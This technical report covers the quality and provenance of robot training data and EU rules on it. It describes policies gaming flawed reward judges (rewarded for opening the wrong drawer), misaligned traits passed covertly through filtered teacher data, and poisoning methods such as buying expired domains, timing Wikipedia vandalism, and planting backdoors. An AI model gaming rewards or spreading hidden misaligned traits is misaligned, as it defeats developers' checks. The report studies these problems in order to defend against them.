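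The value function marked 72% of the frames in successful attempts as positive, and 48% of those in failed attempts. Some of the positive marks in failed attempts may be correct, because an arm can reach for the king and grip it properly before knocking it over. Kripner and Straka also tried a larger value function, which memorised its training episodes and did no better than chance on new ones. Memorisation makes the marks useless because, if V equals the exact sum of the rewards to come, the three terms in the formula for A cancel and A is zero for every action, including the one that toppled the king.

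A developer can guard against memorisation by splitting the attempts in half and marking each half with a value function trained on the other. In the chess task this gave 31.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. *SimPT* (2026) tested another refinement of RECAP's labels over 1,400 simulated trials and reports a success rate of 79.36%, against 76.50% for the standard labels. If the two kinds of labels worked equally well, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

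Some developers use elapsed time as the measure of progress instead. In *UR-VC*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain that this fails because labelling each frame by its position in the episode, from 0 to 1, assigns the same progress to every second. A second in which the robot drops a shirt counts as much as one in which it smooths the shirt. They correct each label by averaging the labels of similar-looking frames from other episodes. With the corrected labels, progress went backwards in 13.4% of frames.

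On a real robot, a policy trained with the corrected labels folded garments successfully in 142 of 180 trials, compared with 131 of 180 for a policy trained without any marks. The difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show how much the correction contributed, since neither policy used uncorrected time labels.

### Rewarding the wrong drawer

Other methods use a model, rather than a person, to judge the whole attempt. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can cause damage that the usual tests miss. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and the researchers improved its policy with scores from Robometer, a model that rates robot attempts from images and the instruction. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers instead trained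 with the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

Robometer passes a normal accuracy test, scoring a success higher than a failure 85% of the time. But when the failure consists of opening the wrong drawer, the figure is 54%, little better than a coin toss. Most failures in the test achieve almost nothing, and these are easy to recognise.

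In the simplest version of this kind of training, the frequency of each outcome is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled, where β controls how far the policy can move from its starting point. Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 17 succeed, 14 open the wrong drawer and 69 do neither, with average rewards of 0.8, 0.75 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the weights are 4.95, 4.48 and 1.49. After rescaling to 100 attempts, there are about 34 successes, 25 wrong drawers and 41 other failures. Successes double, but wrong drawers also nearly double, even though the judge scored them lower than successes, because they scored much higher than the other failures they replace.

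The harm carried over to a real robot arm, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials before training with Robometer and in 24.2% afterwards. The success rate also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5%, so a developer who looked only at success would have approved the new policy. Luo and colleagues largely removed the problem by rescoring each simulated attempt on edited images that showed every object not named in the instruction in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no credit. This fix requires redrawing the images, which is much easier in a simulator than with camera footage.

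General-purpose vision-language models make cruder mistakes when they score robots' performance. *RoboReward* (2026) describes one that gave full marks to a robot still holding a toy monkey above the towel it was meant to place the toy on, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a simulated robot trained on such scores received increasing reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it.

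RECAP is less exposed to these errors because a person decides whether each attempt succeeded, and the value function only assigns credit for that outcome to individual actions. Amin and colleagues list the need for human labelling as a limitation and suggest that future systems might automate it. A developer who automated the labelling would need to check the automated labeller's accuracy on near-misses separately from its overall accuracy.

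### Labels written by models

Robot training data needs descriptions as well as scores. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline for labelling the roughly 60,000 hours of robot recordings and first-person human video used to pretrain a robot policy. Before labelling, the pipeline removes robot episodes with abrupt motion and those in which almost nothing moves for more than 95% of the time. Human annotators remove recordings in which the robot's logged position doesn't match the video. This filtering leaves 50,000 of the original 90,000 hours of robot data.

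A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, then splits each video into steps. For each step it writes a short instruction, names the main object and picks one of 18 labels, such as "pour", "fold" or "attach". Three of the labels cover empty-handed movement, stillness and anything that doesn't fit. The model begins a new step only when the object or the type of action changes, or when a long pause marks a new goal. Like the Russian classification scheme for drone data, the fixed list keeps names consistent but doesn't ensure they are correct. The training set leaves out steps labelled "idle", so if the model wrongly labels a slow, careful insertion "idle", the policy isn't trained on it.

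Several research groups have measured how often machine-generated labels are right. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, had people review 92,465 automatically labelled episodes. An episode passed only if every step was described correctly and every boundary between steps was accurate to within a second. *Physical Words* (2026) compares action names written by a GPT model with human labels. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (2026) reports professional annotators' checks of model-written labels on videos of people at work. Lu and Pan (2026), in *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation*, asked nine people to review labels for 29 tasks performed by a two-armed robot.

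| Source | What people checked | Share judged correct or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | All steps and times in an episode | 49.4% of 92,465 episodes |
| *Physical Words* | Action names | 95% of 500 |
| *Action Intent as a Bridge* | Task instructions | 96.7% of 300 |
| *Action Intent as a Bridge* | "Grasp" labels | 96.4% of 500 |
| *Action Intent as a Bridge* | "Move" labels | 82.4% of 500 |
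| Lu and Pan | Division into steps | 90.5% |
| Lu and Pan | Descriptions of arm actions | 78.7% |

The lowest figure looks much worse than the others mainly because it counts whole episodes. If an episode has five steps and the model gets each one right 87% of the time, it gets all five right in only about half of the episodes. The figure also depends heavily on the source of the recordings. Only 33.4% of the episodes from DROID, a large public robot dataset, passed, and without DROID the overall rate would have been 74%. Feng and colleagues found that many DROID episodes had missing or vague task instructions, so part of the model's error came from the people who recorded the tasks without describing them properly. They still used the wider collection for pretraining, but kept about 15,000 hand-selected episodes for the final stage.

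Lu and Pan also ran part of their labelling three times, and 87.4% of the outputs were the same each time. Repeatability is easier to measure than accuracy because it needs no human reviewers, but it can't reveal a mistake that the model always makes. *Physical Words* describes a mistake that might well repeat, in which the model labelled a finger tapping on the table during a pause as "click" although there was no button. A second model from the same family might make the same mistake, and its agreement would then add as little as a copied verdict on VirusTotal.

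### Traits hidden in number sequences

Some machine-made data carries an influence that no reviewer could see, unlike a wrong action label, which a reviewer can find by watching the video. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a preference for owls or a tendency to behave badly, then had it produce data unrelated to the trait, in most experiments by continuing sequences of numbers. They filtered out every answer that referred to the trait or was not a properly formatted list, and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked questions such as which animal it liked best, the student often showed the teacher's trait. Traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning.

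van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with freely available models. Each teacher was a model with an added instruction to love a particular animal, actor or politician. It wrote 30,000 number sequences, from which the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. The student started as a copy of the same model without the instruction. A control student learned from numbers written by a teacher that had no such instruction.

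In one of the largest effects, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher with a strong preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The data showed almost no sign of this preference. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's sequences from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

The effect was uneven. Students trained on numbers from teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves carried traits more weakly than numbers. A third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect with any trait. Sequences of single digits carried traits more strongly than three-digit numbers, though the researchers had expected the opposite because single digits leave less room for a hidden signal.

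### Why the base model matters

The student usually has to start from the same model as the teacher. A toy model with two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0, shows why. The model answers a number question with a + b, and its score for owls is a. Training the teacher to score owls higher raises a to 1 and leaves b at 0, so the teacher answers number questions with 1.

A student that also starts with a and b at 0 learns to give the answer 1. Since the answer is a + b, training raises both equally, to 0.5. The student's owl score, which is a, is now 0.5, although its training data contained nothing about owls. In a model from another family, the answer might be b + c and the owl score still a. Training that model on the same answers changes b and c and leaves the owl score at 0.

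The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step that reduces some loss, such as the error on "favourite animal: owl". The student then takes one small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs on any inputs at all, with squared error as its loss. The student's loss on the owl question changes by approximately

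change ≈ −c × |J g|²,

where g is the gradient that gave the teacher its trait, J describes how the student's outputs on the number task respond to each parameter, and c is a positive constant. A square can't be negative, so the step either moves the student towards the trait or has no effect on it. With different starting parameters, g and J belong to different networks and nothing fixes the sign.

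The calculation covers one small training step and a teacher that acquired its trait through training. In practice, students take thousands of steps, and most experiments give the teacher its trait through an instruction. The calculation also doesn't predict the size of the effect.

Experiments generally indicate that traits pass more easily between models that share a base model. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different models, but later work found that ordinary language can carry a trait across architectures. Using data from a model with a different base therefore lowers the risk of picking up its traits but does not remove it.

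Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA saves computation by freezing the original network and training a small addition to it, whose size engineers call its rank. In a test of preference for wolves, a Qwen model named the animal in 8.9% of answers without training, 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Training the whole network removed the effect. Changing the standing instruction that precedes every question also largely removed it. With an empty instruction in place of the one used in training, the rank-32 student named wolves 12.9% of the time.

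Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way of passing on behaviour. They did not test OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public and where Cloud and colleagues found the strongest and most consistent effects. Fragility is also only partly reassuring for a receiver, because a test with the wrong instruction can miss a trait that appears in normal use.

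The hidden signal can be in ordinary text as well as in numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases of ordinary text strongly passed on two of five animal preferences, despite strict content filtering. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge can pass on a trait through its scores alone, when the student trains only on its own answers. The researchers did not detect the transfer when the judge was built on a different model. All of these experiments used language models, and whether a value function can pass on a trait to a robot policy in this way is untested.

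Harmful traits can get past a filter too. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, student models became misaligned, meaning prone to harmful behaviour, after training on filtered data from a misaligned teacher model.

### What to ask about the producing machine

Anyone who receives machine-made data needs to know which model and version produced it, whether that model is a policy, a value function or a labelling model. A developer who learns that one release of a labeller confused "push" with "pull" can then relabel only the affected episodes.

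A model's name may not identify its base model, because a company can adapt a public model and release it under a new name. If the receiver's model has the same base, it is safest to get the data, or the judge's scores, from a model with a different base. This protects against hidden traits better than inspecting the data does, and it takes little extra effort if a comparable model is available.

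The receiver also needs the exact, full text of the instructions. In the number experiments, the sentence telling the teacher to love owls was the only cause of the trait, but it did not appear in any of the 10,000 sequences. A labelling model's instructions matter too, because a length limit like the one on SmolVLA's rewritten task descriptions can make the model leave out details that the robot needs.

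The receiver should know what the producer's filter tested for and how much data it removed. A filter that accepts only well-formed numbers checks their format, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the teacher model that generated them. The share removed matters because if a filter rejected two-thirds of a robot's attempts, the remaining ones may come mostly from the easiest starting positions. If the producer also supplies the rejected items, the receiver can apply a different filter later.

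If the producer can't or won't supply these facts, the receiver can run its own control experiment. It trains one copy of its model on the supplied data and another on similar data from a source it trusts. It then asks both copies questions unrelated to the task, with the same standing instruction as in normal use, and compares their answers. The comparison can reveal only traits that someone thinks to ask about.

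## Provenance records and filters that use them

A developer can find out which model produced an episode, or who held the leader arm, only if someone recorded it at the time. The table shows what a provenance record for one robot episode might contain, using fictional entries.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Account "north-lab", operator 3 | Finding everything else the same person supplied |
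| Device | SO-101 arm no. 12, last calibration 2 March | Finding every episode with the same calibration fault |
| Control and software | Human operator, recording program 0.4 | Separating demonstrations from rollouts, and finding episodes from a faulty version |
| Time | 9 March 2026, 14:05 | Matching the episode with events on site, such as a moved camera |
| Task and outcome | "Put the blue cube in the left box", success | Checking the description against the video |
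| Consent | Operator agreed to use in training, nobody else in view | Deciding who may train on it, and handling a withdrawal |
| Changes | Video cropped 12 March, description rewritten by a model, original kept | Undoing a bad change |
| Hash and signature | Two long numbers | Detecting alterations and confirming who vouched for the record |

### A robot test campaign with linked records

Ortega, Wiest and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, built provenance records into software that tests a small wheeled robot in simulation. The robot had to drive to a goal on one of five indoor maps. The researchers set up 400 configurations, which differed in route, obstacles and one navigation setting, and ran each ten times.

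The campaign's records were stored as linked data, in which every fact is a three-part statement, such as "run 17 – used – map 3". The campaign produced 307,127 of these statements, about 77 per run. A program can follow them from a result back to the map, the software settings and the person who drew the map.

Of the 4,000 runs, 290 failed. Eighty of those failures were faults in the test, from eight configurations that started the robot inside the safety margin its navigation software keeps around walls. Excluding those configurations lowers the failure rate from 7.25% to 5.4%. In two other configurations, the robot hit an obstacle in 19 of 20 runs although it had room to pass, which is a weakness in its driving. A list of passes and failures without start positions would not have separated the two problems.

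Ortega and colleagues found that robotics has few standard terms for provenance records, so they had to define their own. They also warn that the initial work may be too much for small groups. Software should fill in as much of the record as possible, since some facts are available only when a real robot starts up, and people don't think to record default settings. A simulator also has exact values for everything it simulates, such as the position of a cube, which a person using a real arm would have to measure.

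### Hashes

A hash is a short number that a program calculates from a file. A toy version might add up all the numbers in the file and keep the last two digits. For joint angles of 50, 40 and 35 degrees, the sum is 125 and the hash is 25. If someone changes the 35 to 36, the hash becomes 26, and anyone who kept the old hash can detect the change.

The toy hash is easy to fool, because swapping the first two angles leaves it at 25. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a number with 256 binary digits. Changing one character of the file changes about half of those digits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 22,900 community episodes used to train SmolVLA would take less than a megabyte.

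### Signatures

A hash offers no protection if an attacker can replace the stored hash along with the file. A signature closes this gap. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. RSA, a widely used method, works like this with unrealistically small numbers:

1. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7.
2. The signer calculates the hash of the record. Suppose it is 5.
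3. The signer raises 5 to the power 7, which gives 78,125, and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature.
4. The receiver raises 14 to the power 3, which gives 2,744, and divides by 33. The remainder is 5.
5. The receiver calculates the hash of the record again. If it is also 5, the signature is valid. If someone has edited the record and the hash is now 6, the check fails.

Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes. In this example, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice.

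Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, apply this to training data. The dataset's creator writes and signs a manifest, a small file that gives the dataset's name, origin and hashes. Before training, the developer checks the signature and recalculates the hashes. Large files get one hash per section. That would suit LeRobot datasets, where many episodes share a file, because a single hash for the whole file would reveal a change but not which episode it affected.

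Stokes and colleagues also write each manifest to a ledger, a shared log that preserves the order of its entries. A signature alone does not prove when someone signed, because the signer may have set the computer's clock to a false time.

### The C2PA guidance for datasets

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification for signed manifests, which its *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) calls an international standard. The specification is best known for its use with photographs and videos, but C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends it to datasets and models.

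An image file can contain its own manifest, but most dataset formats have no place for one, so the manifest goes into a separate "sidecar" file that points to the data. The manifest for a collection lists the address and hash of every file. The guidance recommends listing the training, test and evaluation files separately, because an attacker can also cause harm by changing how the data is divided or the order in which training uses it. For example, moving a test episode into the training set changes no episode, so hashes of the episodes alone would not detect it.

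Models also have manifests, and an adapted model's manifest lists its base model and the data used to adapt it. Someone who receives machine-made data could therefore check whether the model that produced it shares a base with their own, which affects the risk that their model will pick up hidden traits from the data.

### Downloads that differ from the index

Many large datasets contain links to content rather than the content itself. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses of about 400 million images, with a caption for each, and every developer downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit the time between listing and download. When a domain expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses, while the captions in the index stay the same.

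Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. In a local test, they replaced 1,000 images and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of attempts. They also bought expired domains that appeared in ten datasets and, without serving any images, recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way and found none.

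A dataset's creator can record a hash of each image when collecting it, so that images replaced later can be detected. The download program recalculates the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. This also discards many legitimate images, because harmless changes such as resizing alter the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the available images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design an image to match one.

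The hash also has to be calculated early. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Hashes calculated that day would not have protected the dataset from an attacker who had bought those domains the day before.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the creators, six datasets began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The program used for about three-quarters of the downloads gained an option to check them that developers have to switch on. Three large datasets released later, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (February 2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still called such attacks "increasingly practical" and urged organisations to check provenance continuously.

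The published list of SmolVLA's community datasets, which has no version numbers, would need hashes for the same reason.

### Testing one source at a time

With a record of who supplied each item, a developer can also test whether a supplier's data makes the model worse. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, a 2017 paper from IBM Research, describe a filter that does this:

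1. Choose a field from the provenance record, such as the device or the account, and group the data by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another on everything except the first group.
3. Test both models on a trusted test set.
4. If the model trained without the group does better, remove the group for good.
5. Repeat for every other group.

Suppose ten submitters in the steering example supplied ten drives each, and one submitter's drives were all at 30 degrees. A policy trained on all the drives steers 3 degrees and has a squared error of 9 on trusted straight drives. Removing the bad submitter's drives reduces both the steering angle and the error to 0, so the filter removes them. Removing an honest submitter's drives instead increases the steering angle to 3.33 degrees and the error to 11.1, so the filter keeps them.

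An earlier method tests each item individually. Testing by group makes the effect easier to detect and requires far fewer training runs.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated devices that each supplied 50 data points for sorting items into two classes. The attacker's devices supplied points labeled with the wrong class. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Share of devices controlled by the attacker | Accuracy without poison | No filter | Testing by item | Testing by device |
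|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

Testing by device helped most when the attack was severe. The filter did worse than no filter when the attacker controlled only 10% of devices, probably because it removed uncompromised devices. It drops a group whenever the model improves without it, however slightly, and some of those improvements are due to chance.

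The filter also needs enough trusted data. In a similar experiment with two dishonest devices and ten honest ones, it needed at least 120 trusted points to be useful, and with 280 it came close to the result without poisoned data.

*Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, a follow-up by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, adds a threshold. The developer leaves out a group of known good data and measures how much accuracy changes, repeating this 20 times. The filter then removes a group only if leaving it out improves accuracy by more than the average of these changes plus one standard deviation. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 16% of honest groups will exceed the threshold. In a collection of 791 datasets, that would be about 125 honest ones, so a developer might prefer a stricter threshold.

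### The variant without trusted data

If there is no trusted data, the filter randomly splits each group's data into a training half and a test half. It again trains with and without each group, but it also leaves that group's data out of the test.

In the steering example, the worse policy scored better on test data that had the same fault as the training data. If a bad submitter's drives stayed in the test, they would therefore make it look better to keep that submitter's drives in training. The developer can exclude them from the test only because the records link the test drives to their submitter.

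Two dishonest sources can protect each other, though. In a simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, source A supplied points that shifted the model's boundary between the two classes, and source B supplied points that fit the shifted boundary. When the filter left out A's data, the boundary moved back towards the correct position and the model no longer fit B's points, so accuracy fell from 89% to 78% and A looked honest. The proposed remedy is to retest every cleared source whenever the filter catches another, which can raise the number of comparisons from k to about k² for k sources.

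In an experiment with handwritten digits, the variant improved the model when less than 25% of the data was poisoned. At 25%, it did no better than using no filter.

### The cost of testing on a robot

The filter was cheap in these experiments because a computer can test a small classifier on thousands of examples in moments. A robot policy needs physical trials, and the number depends on the size of the effect. If one policy succeeds at a rate p₁ and the other at p₂, the number of trials needed for each is approximately

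n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false finding when there is none. For a drop from 50% to 30%, n is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90. For a drop from 50% to 45%, it is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,562. A developer should therefore plan on about 100 trials per policy to detect a 20-point drop and about 1,600 to detect a 5-point drop. *Physical AI* gives 356 for telling 60% from 70%, within 1% of the formula's result.

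Hugging Face's third community collection has 235 contributors, so testing the effect of removing each one requires 236 policies, including one trained on all the data. If each policy took 15 hours to train, as π0 did to adapt to a single task, training would take 148 days on one machine. With 100 one-minute trials per policy, testing would take 393 hours, or about ten working weeks. With 1,600 trials per policy, it would take about three years. Even then, about six honest contributors would probably appear harmful by chance. Most bad contributors would go undetected, because removing one contributor in 235 would rarely change the success rate by as much as 5 percentage points.

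Pairing the trials so that both policies attempt the task from the same starting positions reduces differences caused by easy or hard positions. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that running a few more trials whenever a fixed-size test is inconclusive invalidates the result. They designed a test that lets developers stop early and needs up to 32% fewer trials than comparable methods.

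*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the test that also gives credit for partial progress. Each trial's result is 0 for a failure, 1 for a success, or a number in between for a partly finished task. The score starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the test multiplies it by 1 + ξ × (new policy's result − old policy's result), where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the test adjusts as it goes. With ξ fixed at 0.5, a success by the new policy and a failure by the old one multiplies the score by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore stop as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row with ξ fixed at 0.5.

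This method needed up to 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. Even a 70% reduction would leave 480 of 1,600 trials, so testing by source is practical mainly for large groups, such as all data from one software version, or for a few suspicious contributors.

### What valid records can miss

A valid signature confirms who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. If someone signs an episode labelled "blue cube" when the cube is red, the signature is still valid. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the decision to trust a manifest is based on the signer's identity. C2PA states in its guiding principles that it does not judge whether provenance data is "good" or "bad".

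A sensor can also be deceived before its reading is signed. Baracaldo and colleagues describe a regulator that trains a model on sensors around factories to learn which emissions make the air worse. A factory manager could release a harmful chemical next to a sensor on days when the air is otherwise clean, so that the model doesn't associate the chemical with bad air. The sensor would measure correctly and sign its reading. Painted decoys would deceive a drone's sensors in the same way.

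One person can also hold many accounts. Suppose the ten bad drives in the steering example come from ten accounts that each supply nine straight drives and one at 30 degrees. Removing any one account leaves 81 straight drives and 9 bad ones, so the policy still steers 3 degrees, the error stays at 9, and the filter finds nothing. Shared accounts cause the opposite problem. Removing the hackathon account from Hugging Face's collection would discard many people's data because of one person's mistakes.

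The filter would also have kept the poisoned episodes in the "!Imperio" experiment, because a backdoor does not necessarily lower the score on a test set that lacks its trigger.

The trusted set can also be wrong. According to *SAGE* (2026), the main problem with defences that rely on verified clean examples is that they assume these examples are pure. If the ten trusted demonstrations came from a dishonest operator, the filter would favour data similar to that operator's.

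### Quarantine and limits per contributor

Quarantine keeps new data outside the training repository while people or programs check it. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Wikipedia, which publishes a copy of its articles twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but an attacker who can predict when the copying program will reach an article can vandalise it just beforehand, so that the published copy keeps the false text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have planted text in 6.5% of English articles this way. If Wikipedia held each copy for a day and applied its trusted editors' corrections before publishing, the share of malicious edits caught would rise from 50% to 90%.

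The delay helps because Wikipedia's editors look for vandalism in the meantime. Holding a robot dataset on a server for a day makes it no safer if nobody watches the videos. It is sensible to start with the checks that take the fewest resources: signatures and hashes, then file format and motion, then a person watching a sample, and training with and without the data only for doubtful cases.

Automatic content filters are a poor substitute for a person. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several on a mixture of 100 planted and 5,040 ordinary examples of mathematical text. The best filter missed most of the planted examples and had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 would mean catching every planted example with no false alarms.

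Filters also remove honest data, sometimes more from one source than from another. *TraceGuard* (2026) warns against treating a removal as proof of bad intent. A developer should therefore ask the submitter before banning the account, since the cause may be a badly calibrated robot arm. Rejected data is also worth keeping outside the training repository, along with the reason for rejecting it. *SAGE* notes that investigations produce confirmed bad examples as well as good ones, and that existing defences use only the good ones.

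A limit on episodes per contributor can make an attack harder to carry out. If an attacker needs 230 poisoned episodes and the limit is 20, the attacker needs 12 accounts. If three episodes are enough, the limit has no effect. With 235 contributors, a limit of 20 would also cut the collection from 50,622 episodes to at most 4,700. A developer could instead set a low limit for new accounts and raise it for people whose identity and earlier data have passed a check, although a patient attacker could submit good data at first.

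### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives a new policy to a few machines first. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 tasks on average and ten robots each perform 50 tasks a day. The chance of seeing the fault is about 39% on the first day and reaches 95% after six days, or 3,000 tasks, by which time the fault would be expected about three times. If the developer updated 1,000 robots at once, the fault would occur about 50 times on the first day.

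The count must include only relevant tasks. The first robotaxis with a new release reveal little about how it handles school buses if they seldom meet one, however many miles they drive. A staged release will also miss a backdoor if the attacker doesn't use the trigger until every machine has the new policy.

To choose which earlier version of a model to roll back to, a developer needs to know which data went into each. Suppose version 1 was trained on batch A, version 2 added batch B, and version 3 added batch C. If version 3 misbehaves because of an episode in batch B, returning to version 2 doesn't help. The C2PA guidance recommends giving every checkpoint, a saved state of a model during training, its own manifest that names the previous checkpoint and the training data. The developer can then return to version 1 and train again on batches B and C without the bad episode. If each of ten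 monthly updates took 15 hours and the bad data arrived in the eighth, repeating the last three would take 45 hours instead of the 150 needed to repeat all ten.

### Removing data later

A developer may need to remove data long after training, because a submitter turns out to be dishonest or an operator withdraws consent. The original file is easy to find, but altered copies are harder. Cropping the video, rewriting the description or merging the episode into a larger collection gives the copy a different hash. A search for the original hash would therefore miss altered copies, such as the recordings in SmolVLA's list with "cropped_resized" added to their names.

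Stokes and colleagues trace copies of bad data through links between manifests. When someone derives a file from another, the new manifest links to the original's manifest, and a model's manifest links to its training data. A search of all the manifests for links to the bad episode finds its copies, then the models trained on those copies, and then the models derived from those models. The search fails wherever someone made a copy without a manifest, and it can't reach copies that others hold privately. The developer still has to retrain each affected model from a checkpoint that predates the data, which is possible only if the developer has kept that checkpoint, the remaining data and the training software.

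## What laws and official guidance require

Most developers can choose whether to record where their data came from and test it before training. The main law limiting this choice is the EU's AI Act, whose strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as identifying people remotely or screening job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU safety law already regulates and that an outside body must assess before sale. The duties fall mainly on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name.

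In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act, postponing its duties on training data and stopping them from applying directly to many robots. The non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces the amendment in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Origin, labels and errors

The European Commission's *Article 10*, as amended, requires providers to have data governance practices for their training, validation and test data. These practices must cover where the data came from and how the provider collected, labelled, cleaned and combined it. They must also cover what the data is supposed to measure, whether there is enough of it, which biases it may contain, and which gaps would prevent compliance.

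Article 10 only requires the practices to be "appropriate for the intended purpose". It does not require a provenance record for each episode, or hashes and signatures. A list of source datasets like the one published for SmolVLA might therefore be enough, although it would not help a developer find every episode from one careless operator.

The data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's non-binding summary of the article omits "to the best extent possible" and calls for datasets free of errors. *Recital 67*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, shows that the standard also covers labels, so mislabelling counts as an error. Data recorded only on dry days could also fall short for a system meant to work in the rain, even if every label were correct.

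The article sets no limit on the share of errors. A provider could hardly defend using the faulty Udacity driving labels, because Roboflow checked every image by hand. Hugging Face's third community collection is a harder case, because a provider and an inspector could reasonably disagree about whether someone should watch all 250 hours of robot video.

A technical standard could settle such disputes, because a provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply. Davenport (2025), head of one of the European standards bodies' working groups, presented Article 10 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. A year later, the EU gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for postponing the duties.

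### Resistance to poisoning

The fifth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour. The provider's safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. The duty on pre-trained components matters to developers who build on a public base model.

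Article 15 doesn't specify how to test for poisoning. A provider who tested the poisoned SmolVLA models with normal instructions would have found nothing wrong, and could claim to have tested for it. Whether that testing was "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" would depend on who could have submitted data. A company that trains on episodes from strangers would need a stronger justification for its testing than one that records all its own data.

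The fourth paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become input for later operation. This would be relevant to a robot that learns from its own attempts, where a value function's mistakes could end up in the next round of training.

The Act gives developers little help in getting information from the people who supply their data. Providers must have a written agreement with companies that supply AI models, tools, services or components for a high-risk system. The rule exempts suppliers who offer these publicly under a free and open-source licence, except for general-purpose AI models. A hobbyist who uploads robot episodes under an open licence would therefore probably have no obligation to the developer under this rule.

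### When the duties begin

Systems that are high-risk because of their use must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment's stated reasons for the postponement include the missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

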